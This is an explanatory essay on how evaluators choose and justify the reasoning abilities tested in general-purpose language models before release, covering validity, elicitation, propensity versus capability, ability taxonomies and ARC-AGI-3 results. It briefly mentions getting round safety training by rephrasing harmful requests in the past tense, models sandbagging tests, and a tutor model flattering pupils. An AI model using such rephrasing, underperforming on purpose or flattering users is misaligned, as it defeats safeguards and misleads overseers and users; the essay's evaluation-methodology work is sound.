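# Choosing which reasoning abilities to test in a general-purpose language model before release, and arguing that the tests cover enough

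## What is a test battery, and what decision does it serve?

A test battery is a set of tests that together support one overall judgement. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run batteries on new large language models before public release. These models are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then write text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. The judgement is usually whether the model is fit for release, and on what terms. Many of the tests concern reasoning, which means working out an answer from given information instead of recalling it.

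### Why nobody can list the uses in advance

A spam filter has one job, so its testers can choose a measure that suits it, such as the share of spam it catches or the share of legitimate mail it wrongly blocks. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) says that in good evaluations of older predictive models, testers based the measure on a theory of what the model was for. This link between purpose and measure is largely missing for general-purpose models.

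The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This generality comes from training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. The developer first trains the model on billions or trillions of examples from many subjects, then refines it, and then often lets other companies build on it. For example, a company may run its customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and the people who tested the model may never know about the chatbot.

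People can use a general-purpose model for any task they can put into words, and small differences in wording can matter. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got round models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Testers can add that case to their list once they know of it, but they can't list every case. Bommasani, Liang and Lee, in *Language Models are Changing AI*, accept that the list will be incomplete and ask testers to name the major scenarios they have left out.

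### A small battery

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant for office work and for tutoring school pupils. Its testers cannot try every email, spreadsheet and homework question, so they pick five abilities and write 200 questions for each.

| Category | Two of its facets | A sample item | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical reasoning | percentages; unit conversion | An invoice of £480 includes 20% tax. What was the price before tax? | £400 |
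| Deductive reasoning | conditionals; "all" and "some" | Every approved contract has two signatures. This one has one. Is it approved? | No |
| Temporal reasoning | order of events; durations | A meeting starts at 10:50 and lasts 85 minutes. When does it end? | 12:15 |
| Causal reasoning | rival causes; effects of a change | Sales rose after a new logo appeared, in a month when the firm also halved its prices. Does the rise show that the logo worked? | No |
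| Reasoning about other people's beliefs | mistaken beliefs; missing information | A pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. What does the pupil wrongly believe? | That one adds the tops and adds the bottoms |

Each row is a category, a named ability under which the testers group their items. A facet is a distinct part of a category. Putting events in order and adding up durations are both facets of temporal reasoning, and a model could be good at the first and poor at the second. The 200 temporal items, with a rule for marking them, make a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches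 the right one.

The five benchmarks together make up the battery, and all are behavioural tests. The testers judge only the model's outputs, so two models that answer 12:15 get the same mark even if they reach that answer in quite different ways.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do. The tutoring assistant may find the mistake in the fraction sum every time a tester asks it to, but still reply with praise in a long chat with a pupil who is proud of the answer. Testers would not discover this by asking another thousand fraction questions.

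Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a workplace version: a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks, but has a bias about age or gender, will produce poor assignments that have nothing to do with lack of skill. They also put the difference into mathematics. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of getting an item right is

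P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities do not work like that, since a model can have too much of one as well as too little. For these Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one and rescale the product, so that success is likeliest in the middle of a band and drops off on both sides.

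Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Although the arithmetic is easy, both do worse on average than if they had chosen the 50% chance of $30.

The experiments used easy questions so that models would not fail for lack of ability. The researchers pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and readiness to answer when unsure. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This shows fairly directly that capability scores leave out part of what determines how a model behaves. A reasoning battery yields capability scores,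 so even excellent results would not justify the company in telling parents that the tutor will not flatter their children.

### Failing an item without lacking the ability

A model can get an item wrong for reasons other than lack of ability. The prompt may have been unclear, or the testers may have withheld a calculator or a calendar that the finished product will have. They may also have set the reasoning effort too low. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and testers can usually control how much they write. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups tools, settings and limits on computation under the "operational context" of a test. A score is hard to interpret without that context. In some experiments, models have also done worse on tests than they do elsewhere, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging.

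Ten governments and government bodies, including the EU, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works to improve such testing. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model shows little about what the model could do with a better one. Testers address this through capability elicitation, which means experimenting with prompts and settings to bring out the ability they want to measure.

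Elicitation can also make a model's score too high. This happens when a tester keeps adjusting the prompt until the model gets a particular set of questions right, because the prompt is then fitted to those questions. The Network therefore recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for a first look, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. The 200 temporal items might be split into 5, 145 and 50. If the model gets 90% of those 50 right, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The Network offers its percentages only as a starting point, and here the testers would probably do better to tune on fewer items and score on more.

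The highest setting is not always the right one either. More reasoning effort costs more money, and if the company plans to sell the assistant on a low setting, scores from the high setting describe a product that no customer will use. Testers should run the model as sold when the results will support a promise to customers, and try to get the most out of it when they want to know what a determined criminal could do with it.

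### Five decisions and the evidence for each

Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments already base highly consequential release decisions partly on test results. A voluntary EU code makes this link formal for models with systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the code commit to analysing each such risk, partly through model evaluations, and then deciding whether to proceed with development, sale or use. In practice, a developer can release the model, restrict it, add safeguards, warn users, or test further.

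Before releasing the assistant, the company wants evidence that the model can do office and tutoring work. Good scores provide this fairly directly if the model is tested under the conditions in which it will be sold. The company may also want evidence that the model cannot do certain things, such as help a novice make a weapon. This is much harder to get, because low scores can result from a bad prompt rather than inability. They are useful evidence only after skilled people have tried hard to draw out the ability and failed.

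Restricting the release makes sense when results differ between kinds of work or groups of users, so the testers need a separate score for each. If the assistant handles invoices well but misses pupils' mistakes, the company can sell it to offices and hold back the tutor. The company can also release the model to a small group first, offer it only through its own online service, or forbid some uses in the licence.

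A developer may add safeguards on much weaker evidence. In 2025 several companies released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But a safeguard needs its own tests, because the capability scores describe the model without it.

Warnings need to describe the specific errors a model makes. Someone planning a night shift can use a warning that the model is "often wrong about durations that run past midnight", but not a score of "93% on temporal reasoning". To write a warning that specific, somebody has to read the wrong answers and sort them by facet.

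Further testing makes sense when the results cannot settle the decision, for instance because the margin of error includes the pass mark, or because all the leading models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. More automated benchmarks may not help. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Alternatives include red-teaming, in which people look for failures and adapt their questions as they go, and a trial in a real workplace.

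This is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle their purpose before they choose tests. The purpose also determines whether to report average accuracy, which suits a question about typical performance, or worst-case results, which suit a question about risk.

### Whether the score means what people take it to mean

Each of these decisions treats a score as a sign of something beyond the test items. The company asks when an 85-minute meeting ends to find out whether the model can manage a calendar. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures (psychologists call something that nobody can observe directly, like reasoning, a "construct"). Content validity, which is narrower, is the degree to which the items represent all parts of the concept.

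Both ideas come from the testing of people, and so does the most useful account of how tests go wrong. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A score on a single arithmetic test might justify a claim about homework help but not one about company accounts. Messick also named two threats to validity and held that both are present in every assessment.

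Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits important parts of the concept it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses those questions will contain hard reasoning but hardly any awkward arithmetic, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can correctly total an invoice for 1,847 units at £36.79 each.

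The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something other than the concept being tested affects the scores. A required answer format, for example, can lower them. About 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs. A model that correctly works out 12:15 but leaves out a bracket may get no credit for its temporal reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

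Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well. Similarly, if a logic puzzle was in a language model's training text, the model can repeat the solution without working it out. A quirk in the options of a multiple-choice question can also give the answer away.

One benchmark can easily have both faults. For example, it might consist of 200 temporal puzzles from a popular website, all about the order of events. It wouldn't test reasoning about durations, and the model would probably have seen the answers, so a score of 98% would be very weak evidence that the model can reason about time.

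What counts as "something besides the concept" is open to dispute, as Messick admitted. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader ability that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power". A correct total with a clumsy explanation is fine when the assistant does office work, but explaining is most of the job when it tutors. The testers have to say what the assistant is for and which abilities that purpose requires, because they cannot settle the question from the items alone.

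The company in the example has not done so yet. It chose five categories because five fit in a small table. Which categories should it have chosen, and how can it defend that choice to an outsider who asks why it tested these and no others?

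## What kinds of reasoning are there to test?

The five categories in the example mix two ways of sorting questions. "Deductive" describes how a conclusion follows from the given information, while "temporal" describes what the conclusion is about. The question about when the 85-minute meeting ends is both, because it concerns time and its answer follows with certainty. A usable catalogue therefore needs to classify every test item by both its kind of inference and its subject matter.

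In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind list the abilities they think a system would need to match the full range of human thinking, which is roughly what they mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). They took the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and they define each ability in a sentence or two.

### Five kinds of inference

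Deductive reasoning goes from premises to a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. It requires a grasp of logical words such as "not", "or" and "all". Inductive reasoning goes from particular observations to a general conclusion, which is only probable. Burnell and colleagues give the example of concluding that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. That conclusion is a prediction about a single new case, not a generalization, so testers should probably include items of both kinds.

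Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some observations. Unlike induction, it requires coming up with a hypothesis that is not already in the data. Analogical reasoning means noticing a similarity between two situations and using knowledge of one to draw a conclusion about the other. DeepMind's researchers define mathematical reasoning as calculation, including basic arithmetic and algebra.

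| Kind of inference | Sample item | Right answer | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deductive | The finance team pays an invoice over £500 only if a manager has signed it. It has paid this one, for £700. Did a manager sign it? | Yes | "There is not enough information" |
| Inductive | A café sold 40, 42, 41 and 43 ice creams on four sunny Saturdays, and 12 and 10 on two rainy ones. Roughly how many will it sell next Saturday if it rains? | About 11 | About 31, the average of all six days |
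| Abductive | The pavement is wet outside one house only. The sky has been clear all day, and a hose lies on the lawn. What probably happened? | Someone used the hose | It rained |
| Analogical | A thermostat is to a room's temperature as what is to a car's speed? | Cruise control | A speedometer, which measures speed but does not regulate it |
| Mathematical | What do 1,847 units cost at £36.79 each? | £67,951.13 | £67,851.13, which looks plausible and is £100 out |

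A computer can mark the deductive and mathematical items because each has one right answer. The abductive item is harder to mark, since "a neighbour washed a car there" is also a reasonable explanation. Testers can make marking easier by asking the model to choose one of four explanations. But then the model never has to think of a hypothesis, which is what distinguishes abduction from induction, so the test leaves out most of the concept.

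Burnell and colleagues would not normally count automatic pattern matching as reasoning, but this is also in tension with their statement that their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. A behavioural test cannot show directly whether a model worked out that a manager signed the invoice or matched the question to many similar ones. Testers can change the names, the numbers and the setting. If accuracy then drops sharply, the model was probably matching patterns. Accuracy that holds up is decent evidence of reasoning but not proof, because the model may have learned a more flexible pattern.

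### Five subjects to reason about

Temporal reasoning concerns the order and duration of events and the constraints time imposes. Spatial reasoning concerns the positions, orientations and movements of objects. Causal reasoning concerns causes and their effects. Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of gravity, momentum, force and the fact that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. Theory of mind means working out what other people believe, want, feel or intend.

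| Subject | Sample item | Right answer | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | A night shift starts at 22:40 and lasts 7 hours 35 minutes. When does it end? | 06:15 | 05:15, from losing the hour that the minutes add up to |
| Space | You face north, turn right, turn right again, then turn left. Which way do you face? | East | West, as if "left" always meant west |
| Cause and effect | Towns with more fire engines have more fires. Would a town have fewer fires if it sold its engines? | No, large towns simply have more of both | Yes |
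| Everyday physics | A marble is in a cup. Someone turns the cup upside down on a table, lifts it straight up and puts it in the fridge. Where is the marble? | On the table | In the fridge |
| Other minds | Ana puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Ana look first? | In the drawer | On the shelf |

The item about the keys is a version of the Sally–Anne test, which developmental psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that people can hold false beliefs. The test is so well known that a model may have memorised the answer. Changing one detail is a good way to check for this. If Ana watches through the window while Ben moves the keys, she will look on the shelf, and a model that still answers "in the drawer" was probably repeating a memorised answer.

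Five subjects and five kinds of inference make 25 combinations. Working out when the night shift ends is mathematical reasoning about time. Expecting a bus at 8:49 because buses came at 8:04, 8:19 and 8:34 is inductive. If a kitchen clock in London is an hour behind a phone on the last Sunday in March, the best explanation is that the clocks have just gone forward, and inferring this is abductive. A benchmark of 200 sums about durations could be called "temporal reasoning" without testing induction or abduction. Testers do not have to cover every combination (a mathematical item about other people's beliefs would be rather contrived), but they should know which ones they have left out.

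Each subject also divides into facets. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits spatial reasoning into three. The first is combining relations, such as working out where A is relative to C when A is left of B and B is above C. The second is transforming a scene, for example by rotating it or seeing it from someone else's position. The third is keeping track of a position through a series of moves. On English items, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49% right on combining relations, 28% on transforming scenes and 62% on tracking moves. The 46% average alone would not have shown that the model was close to guessing on rotations and viewpoints. The model is tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out any steps, so its scores are not evidence about frontier models. The three facets are still a good starting point for anyone writing spatial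 items.

### Planning and knowledge of one's own limits

Two further abilities are not kinds of inference or subjects, but a lot of reasoning depends on them.

Planning means working out a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. In a short test item, a loaf might need 40 minutes in the oven and a pie 30, with only one oven and room for one dish at a time. If both must be ready by 18:00, the latest time to start baking is 16:50. A model that answers 17:20 has scheduled each dish separately, without accounting for the shared oven. In longer tasks, the typical failure is a plan in which every step looks sensible but an early step makes a later one impossible.

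Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. To test it, a tester can give the model a firm's accounts for January and ask what the firm spent on travel in March. The model should answer that the January accounts don't show March spending, and it fails if it invents a precise figure. Testers need many answers with a stated confidence to measure calibration, which is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. If the model says it is 90% sure of each of 50 answers, about 45 should be right. If only 35 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. For an office assistant, metacognition probably matters more than skill with analogies, because users who know which answers are doubtful can check them.

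### Why time and space do not count as "reasoning"

Burnell and colleagues group all these abilities, and many others, into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties. Theory of mind belongs to social cognition.

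The paper's reasoning faculty contains only the five kinds of inference. The paper puts time, space, cause and everyday physics under problem solving, in a group called commonsense problem solving. It doesn't argue separately for this placement, but the placement follows from the definitions. Reasoning means drawing valid conclusions, while problem solving also includes understanding the problem, recalling the relevant facts, breaking the task into parts, making a plan and carrying it out.

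To answer the night-shift question, a model has to know that an hour has 60 minutes and that the clock restarts at midnight, and then add correctly. DeepMind's researchers list knowledge about time separately, under memory. A tester can't tell from an answer of 05:15 whether the model lacked that knowledge or added incorrectly, but can find out with simpler items, such as how many minutes there are in 7 hours 35 minutes (455), or what time comes one hour after 23:30.

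The boundaries are not very tidy. Arithmetic comes under reasoning, but applying mathematics to a problem comes under problem solving, as does "fluid reasoning", the ability to find a pattern and use it on a new problem. Burnell and colleagues call the scheme a starting point, and it would take statistical analysis, not just definitions, to establish whether tests of the ten faculties produce ten different scores. But the scheme is useful to testers because it separates the abilities a task requires from the task itself, which helps them trace a failure to its cause.

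### Comparing a model with people

DeepMind's researchers also propose testing these faculties in three stages. Testers first run the model on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, range from easy to very hard for people, and come in several formats. They should also be secret, so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should audit them.

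A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. In the last stage, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the model outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues think a model below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real-world work.

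Ranking a model against people makes sense for a project that wants to know how close machines are to human intelligence, but it is less suited to deciding whether a product is good enough. If 95% of adults get all 50 questions about meeting times right, a model that gets 49 right outperforms at most 5% of them. A model that gets one in five very hard probability questions right might outperform nearly everyone in the sample and still be no use to an actuary. The company with the office assistant needs to know the error rate as well as the percentile. Burnell and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that cognitive tests cannot replace tests of the actual work a system will do, and that researchers have yet to show how weakness in each faculty affects real tasks.

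Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testers can cover little of the list at present. They argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so models may have trained on them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a blog post introducing the framework, added executive functions to the gaps and announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties.

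Planning, knowing one's own limits and reasoning about other minds all fall under faculties on that list. A company that chooses its tests from benchmarks that are easy to find will therefore tend to test mathematics thoroughly and these three abilities hardly at all.

### Failures that people collected in 2023

An older way of listing kinds of reasoning was to start from mistakes. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) collected wrong answers, mostly from Twitter, and sorted them into eleven categories, including reasoning, logic, mathematics, factual errors, coding and bias. Borji said that the choice of categories was arbitrary and that one failure could belong to several.

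This list and DeepMind's define "reasoning" differently. Borji used the word for spatial, temporal, physical, psychological and commonsense reasoning, put deduction and induction under "logic", and gave arithmetic its own category. Burnell and colleagues do almost exactly the reverse. Two companies could each publish a "reasoning score", one based on each list, from tests that share hardly any questions.

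The failures themselves now look quaint:

- Joe arrived at a party before the speaker and before David, and both of them arrived before John. ChatGPT could not say who came first (Joe).
- Six people sit side by side in a row. A and P have the end seats, S and Z have the two middle ones, and R is on A's left. ChatGPT could not say who is on P's right (X).
- Mike's mother has four children, and three of them are Luis, Drake and Matilda. ChatGPT said that nobody could work out the fourth name from this.
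- A speaker was 6 when their sister was half that age, and is now 70. ChatGPT made the sister 73 instead of 67.
- ChatGPT denied that 103 is prime, on the grounds that both 3 and 101 divide it.

A leading model would now very probably get all of these right. Borji had already noted one fix by the end of January 2023, when a new version of ChatGPT worked out that a trophy did not fit in a suitcase because the suitcase was too small. The arithmetic mistakes are the most outdated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) mentioned in passing that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The old puzzles have also been on the internet for years, so a correct answer to one of them is poor evidence that a model can reason.

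The archive was also weak evidence even when it was new, because people post a chatbot's answers on Twitter for being funny rather than typical. Borji's collection shows that ChatGPT could make each of these mistakes, but not how often it made them.

Some of the items are also debatable. Borji asked how many birds are left on a branch after someone shoots one of five, and counted "four" as a failure because the other birds would fly away. "None" is the traditional answer to the riddle, but an arithmetic teacher would mark it wrong. Borji blamed this failure on ChatGPT's lack of a "world model", an internal picture of how things and people behave. Results from an unusual set of computer games have since weakened that explanation as a general account of language models.

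### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of visual puzzles meant to be new to whoever attempts them. The first two versions were static, but the third, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted moves at each turn. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan. The task therefore combines induction, abduction, spatial reasoning and planning.

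The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number made by people playing for the first time. A model gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In March the best score by a leading model was 0.51%. In the spring the Foundation reviewed 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the Foundation found three recurring kinds of error, which explained why both models stayed below 1%. By July the best score was 7.78%.

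Those low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves, so they made language models look worse at learning unfamiliar rules than they were. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and compressed the record of the game when it grew long. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

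Models released since then have done far better under both conditions. The Foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Foundation's "provider adapter" also lets the model keep its reasoning between moves. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
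| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also reports that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Those rules and notes are a world model in a fairly literal sense, so Borji's explanation looks dated.

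The gap between the two columns is about memory more than reasoning. The adapter lets Gemini 4 Argon keep its train of thought between moves, but doesn't make it twice as good at planning. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because it is the same for every model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, which for a company's own product means the setup that customers will get.

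In March, *ARC-AGI-3* *(2026)*, the paper that introduced the games, described them as the only general test of their kind that models had not yet mastered. That stopped being true within six months. Models have also mastered the static puzzles of the second version. Faisal reports that the winner of the Foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on them, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The Foundation is now working on a fourth version, planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

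### Building and planning in three dimensions

The ARC games take place on a flat grid. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) tests spatial reasoning in three dimensions with 22 tasks containing 285 subtasks. A program or a physics simulation marks the answers, so a model cannot pass by giving a merely plausible description. In some tasks, the model must state exact facts about shapes, such as which edges must exist given a set of labelled corners. In others, it must construct something, such as a hemisphere out of Lego bricks. The planning tasks require a series of actions, such as reshaping a landscape so that rain collects in the right places.

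| Type of task | Subtasks | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact facts about shapes | 75 | 74.7% | 81.3% | 49.3% |
| Construction | 171 | 51.9% | 51.4% | 30.2% |
| Planning | 39 | 50.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 285 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 34.9% |

The models earned these scores without tools. Vira and Harris see a steady decline from facts to construction to planning in all three models. The drop from facts to construction is large. The drop from construction to planning is much less certain, because with 39 planning subtasks the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, and GPT-5.2's scores on the two differ by only 1.9 points.

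Longer thinking helped up to a point. On the tasks about shapes, GPT-5.2's score rose from 4% to 76% as the limit on its output increased from 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 32,768. Doubling that limit brought no gain. Letting the models run code helped a lot on tasks where a standard program could do the geometry. On one such task, dividing a set of points into triangles, GPT-5.2's score rose from 16% to 64%.

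Gemini and Claude most often failed by giving an answer whose parts each made sense but which, as a whole, broke one of the rules. In one task, a model placed two lines across a square and reasoned correctly about how many pieces they would make, but produced a four-sided piece where the task required a five-sided one. Borji's seating puzzle has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since each clue about the row is simple but the answer must satisfy all of them together. That puzzle is no longer a useful test, but the same weakness appeared in much harder problems. GPT-5.2 more often gave up, though giving up was common in all three models. On one of the triangle problems, a model returned nothing because it judged the problem too large to compute.

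All three models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026. ARC scores rose quickly, so current models would probably do considerably better here too, although success on flat grids is only indirect evidence about solid objects. The first task to rerun on a new model is levelling terrain in a sequence of steps. All three models scored zero on it, with and without tools.

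## Where should the list of categories come from?

The company with the office and tutoring assistant now has twelve candidates: five kinds of inference, five subjects, planning, and knowledge of one's own limits. It still needs a reason for choosing which ones to test. Researchers have based their lists on the study of human intelligence, how people will use a model, and the mental work that individual tasks require. Developers and governments also work from risks and the law. The lists overlap less than one might expect. For example, only one has a separate heading for reasoning about time.

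### Abilities that psychologists found in people

For more than a century, psychologists have given people large collections of tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. People who are good at completing a series of numbers also tend to be good at completing a pattern of shapes, though their vocabulary may be ordinary. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such groups of tests. It uses the correlations between scores to infer a smaller number of underlying abilities that could account for them.

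The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model arranges cognitive abilities in three layers. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. Induction, for example, is a narrow ability within the broad ability of fluid reasoning. The general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of what scores on all the tests have in common.

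Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to measure progress towards AGI, which they define as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch, and split long-term memory into storing and retrieving. That gave them ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
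| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
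| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Write down what a speaker said | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the row for reasoning still shows what the method counts as reasoning. Induction gets four points, deduction and theory of mind get two each, and planning gets one. The last point is for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost that point and half of those for induction. The ARC games also require a player to discover unstated rules, and GPT-6 Astra's results on them suggest that a current model would do much better.

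There are good reasons to start from people. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and CHC summarises a very large amount of evidence about them. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, nearly all the major intelligence tests that a clinician gives to one person at a time had moved towards CHC by the 2000s. CHC also predates language models, and a developer that adopts the whole list cannot quietly leave out whatever its own model is bad at.

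Another argument is that workarounds can hide a missing ability. A model that remembers nothing between sessions can still seem to know a project well if somebody pastes the whole project into every prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". The workaround is expensive, and they expect it to fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated context. A short test of project work might not reveal the problem, but asking the model what it learned the day before would.

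### Why a human list may not fit a machine

A list of human abilities may suit a machine poorly, because the machine may lack some of them harmlessly and have others that no person has. A text-only assistant can score zero for hearing and still handle invoices just as well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that working memory and processing speed are useful for explaining people but not very informative about AI.

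A test whose maximum score is set for people cannot measure how far a model exceeds that level. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for holding short pieces of text in working memory, although GPT-5 could handle much longer documents. That improvement showed up in the reading scores instead.

Intelligence tests also rely on many assumptions about whoever takes them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this with hiring. An employer looks for the skills that distinguish one applicant from another and assumes that every applicant can perceive, reason and communicate well enough to do ordinary work. Employers don't check whether an accountant understands that a file still exists after someone closes the folder, but testers may have to check this with a machine.

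A sound theory can still be applied in different ways. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that CHC fixes the broad structure, but researchers must decide how to adapt the tests, which memory aids to allow and how much each ability counts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC, but keeps only five domains and gives half the weight to sensing and moving. A system with perfect scores for thinking but no body would get 50% under that scheme, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct anything for the missing body.

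Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Separate scores deal fairly well with human abilities that a product doesn't need, since a company that sells a text-only assistant can ignore the zero for hearing. They don't help with abilities that people lack, because a list based on human abilities leaves those out. DeepMind's list of ten faculties has the same limitation.

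### What people will use the model for

The rival approach starts with the situations in which people might use a model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models took this approach in Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), published in November 2022. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the team mapped these situations before choosing what to test. They call each situation a scenario and describe it by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, who wrote it and when.

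Suppose the company with the assistant lists four tasks (summarising, answering questions, drafting and extracting figures), three domains (customers' emails, contracts and school essays) and two languages (English and Welsh). That makes 24 scenarios. If the testers have data for nine, they can see which 15 are missing, and may find that these include all 12 Welsh ones. If they had collected nine good benchmarks without such a list, they would have had nothing to compare the collection with. Bommasani and colleagues say this distinguishes HELM from earlier collections, which just listed their tests.

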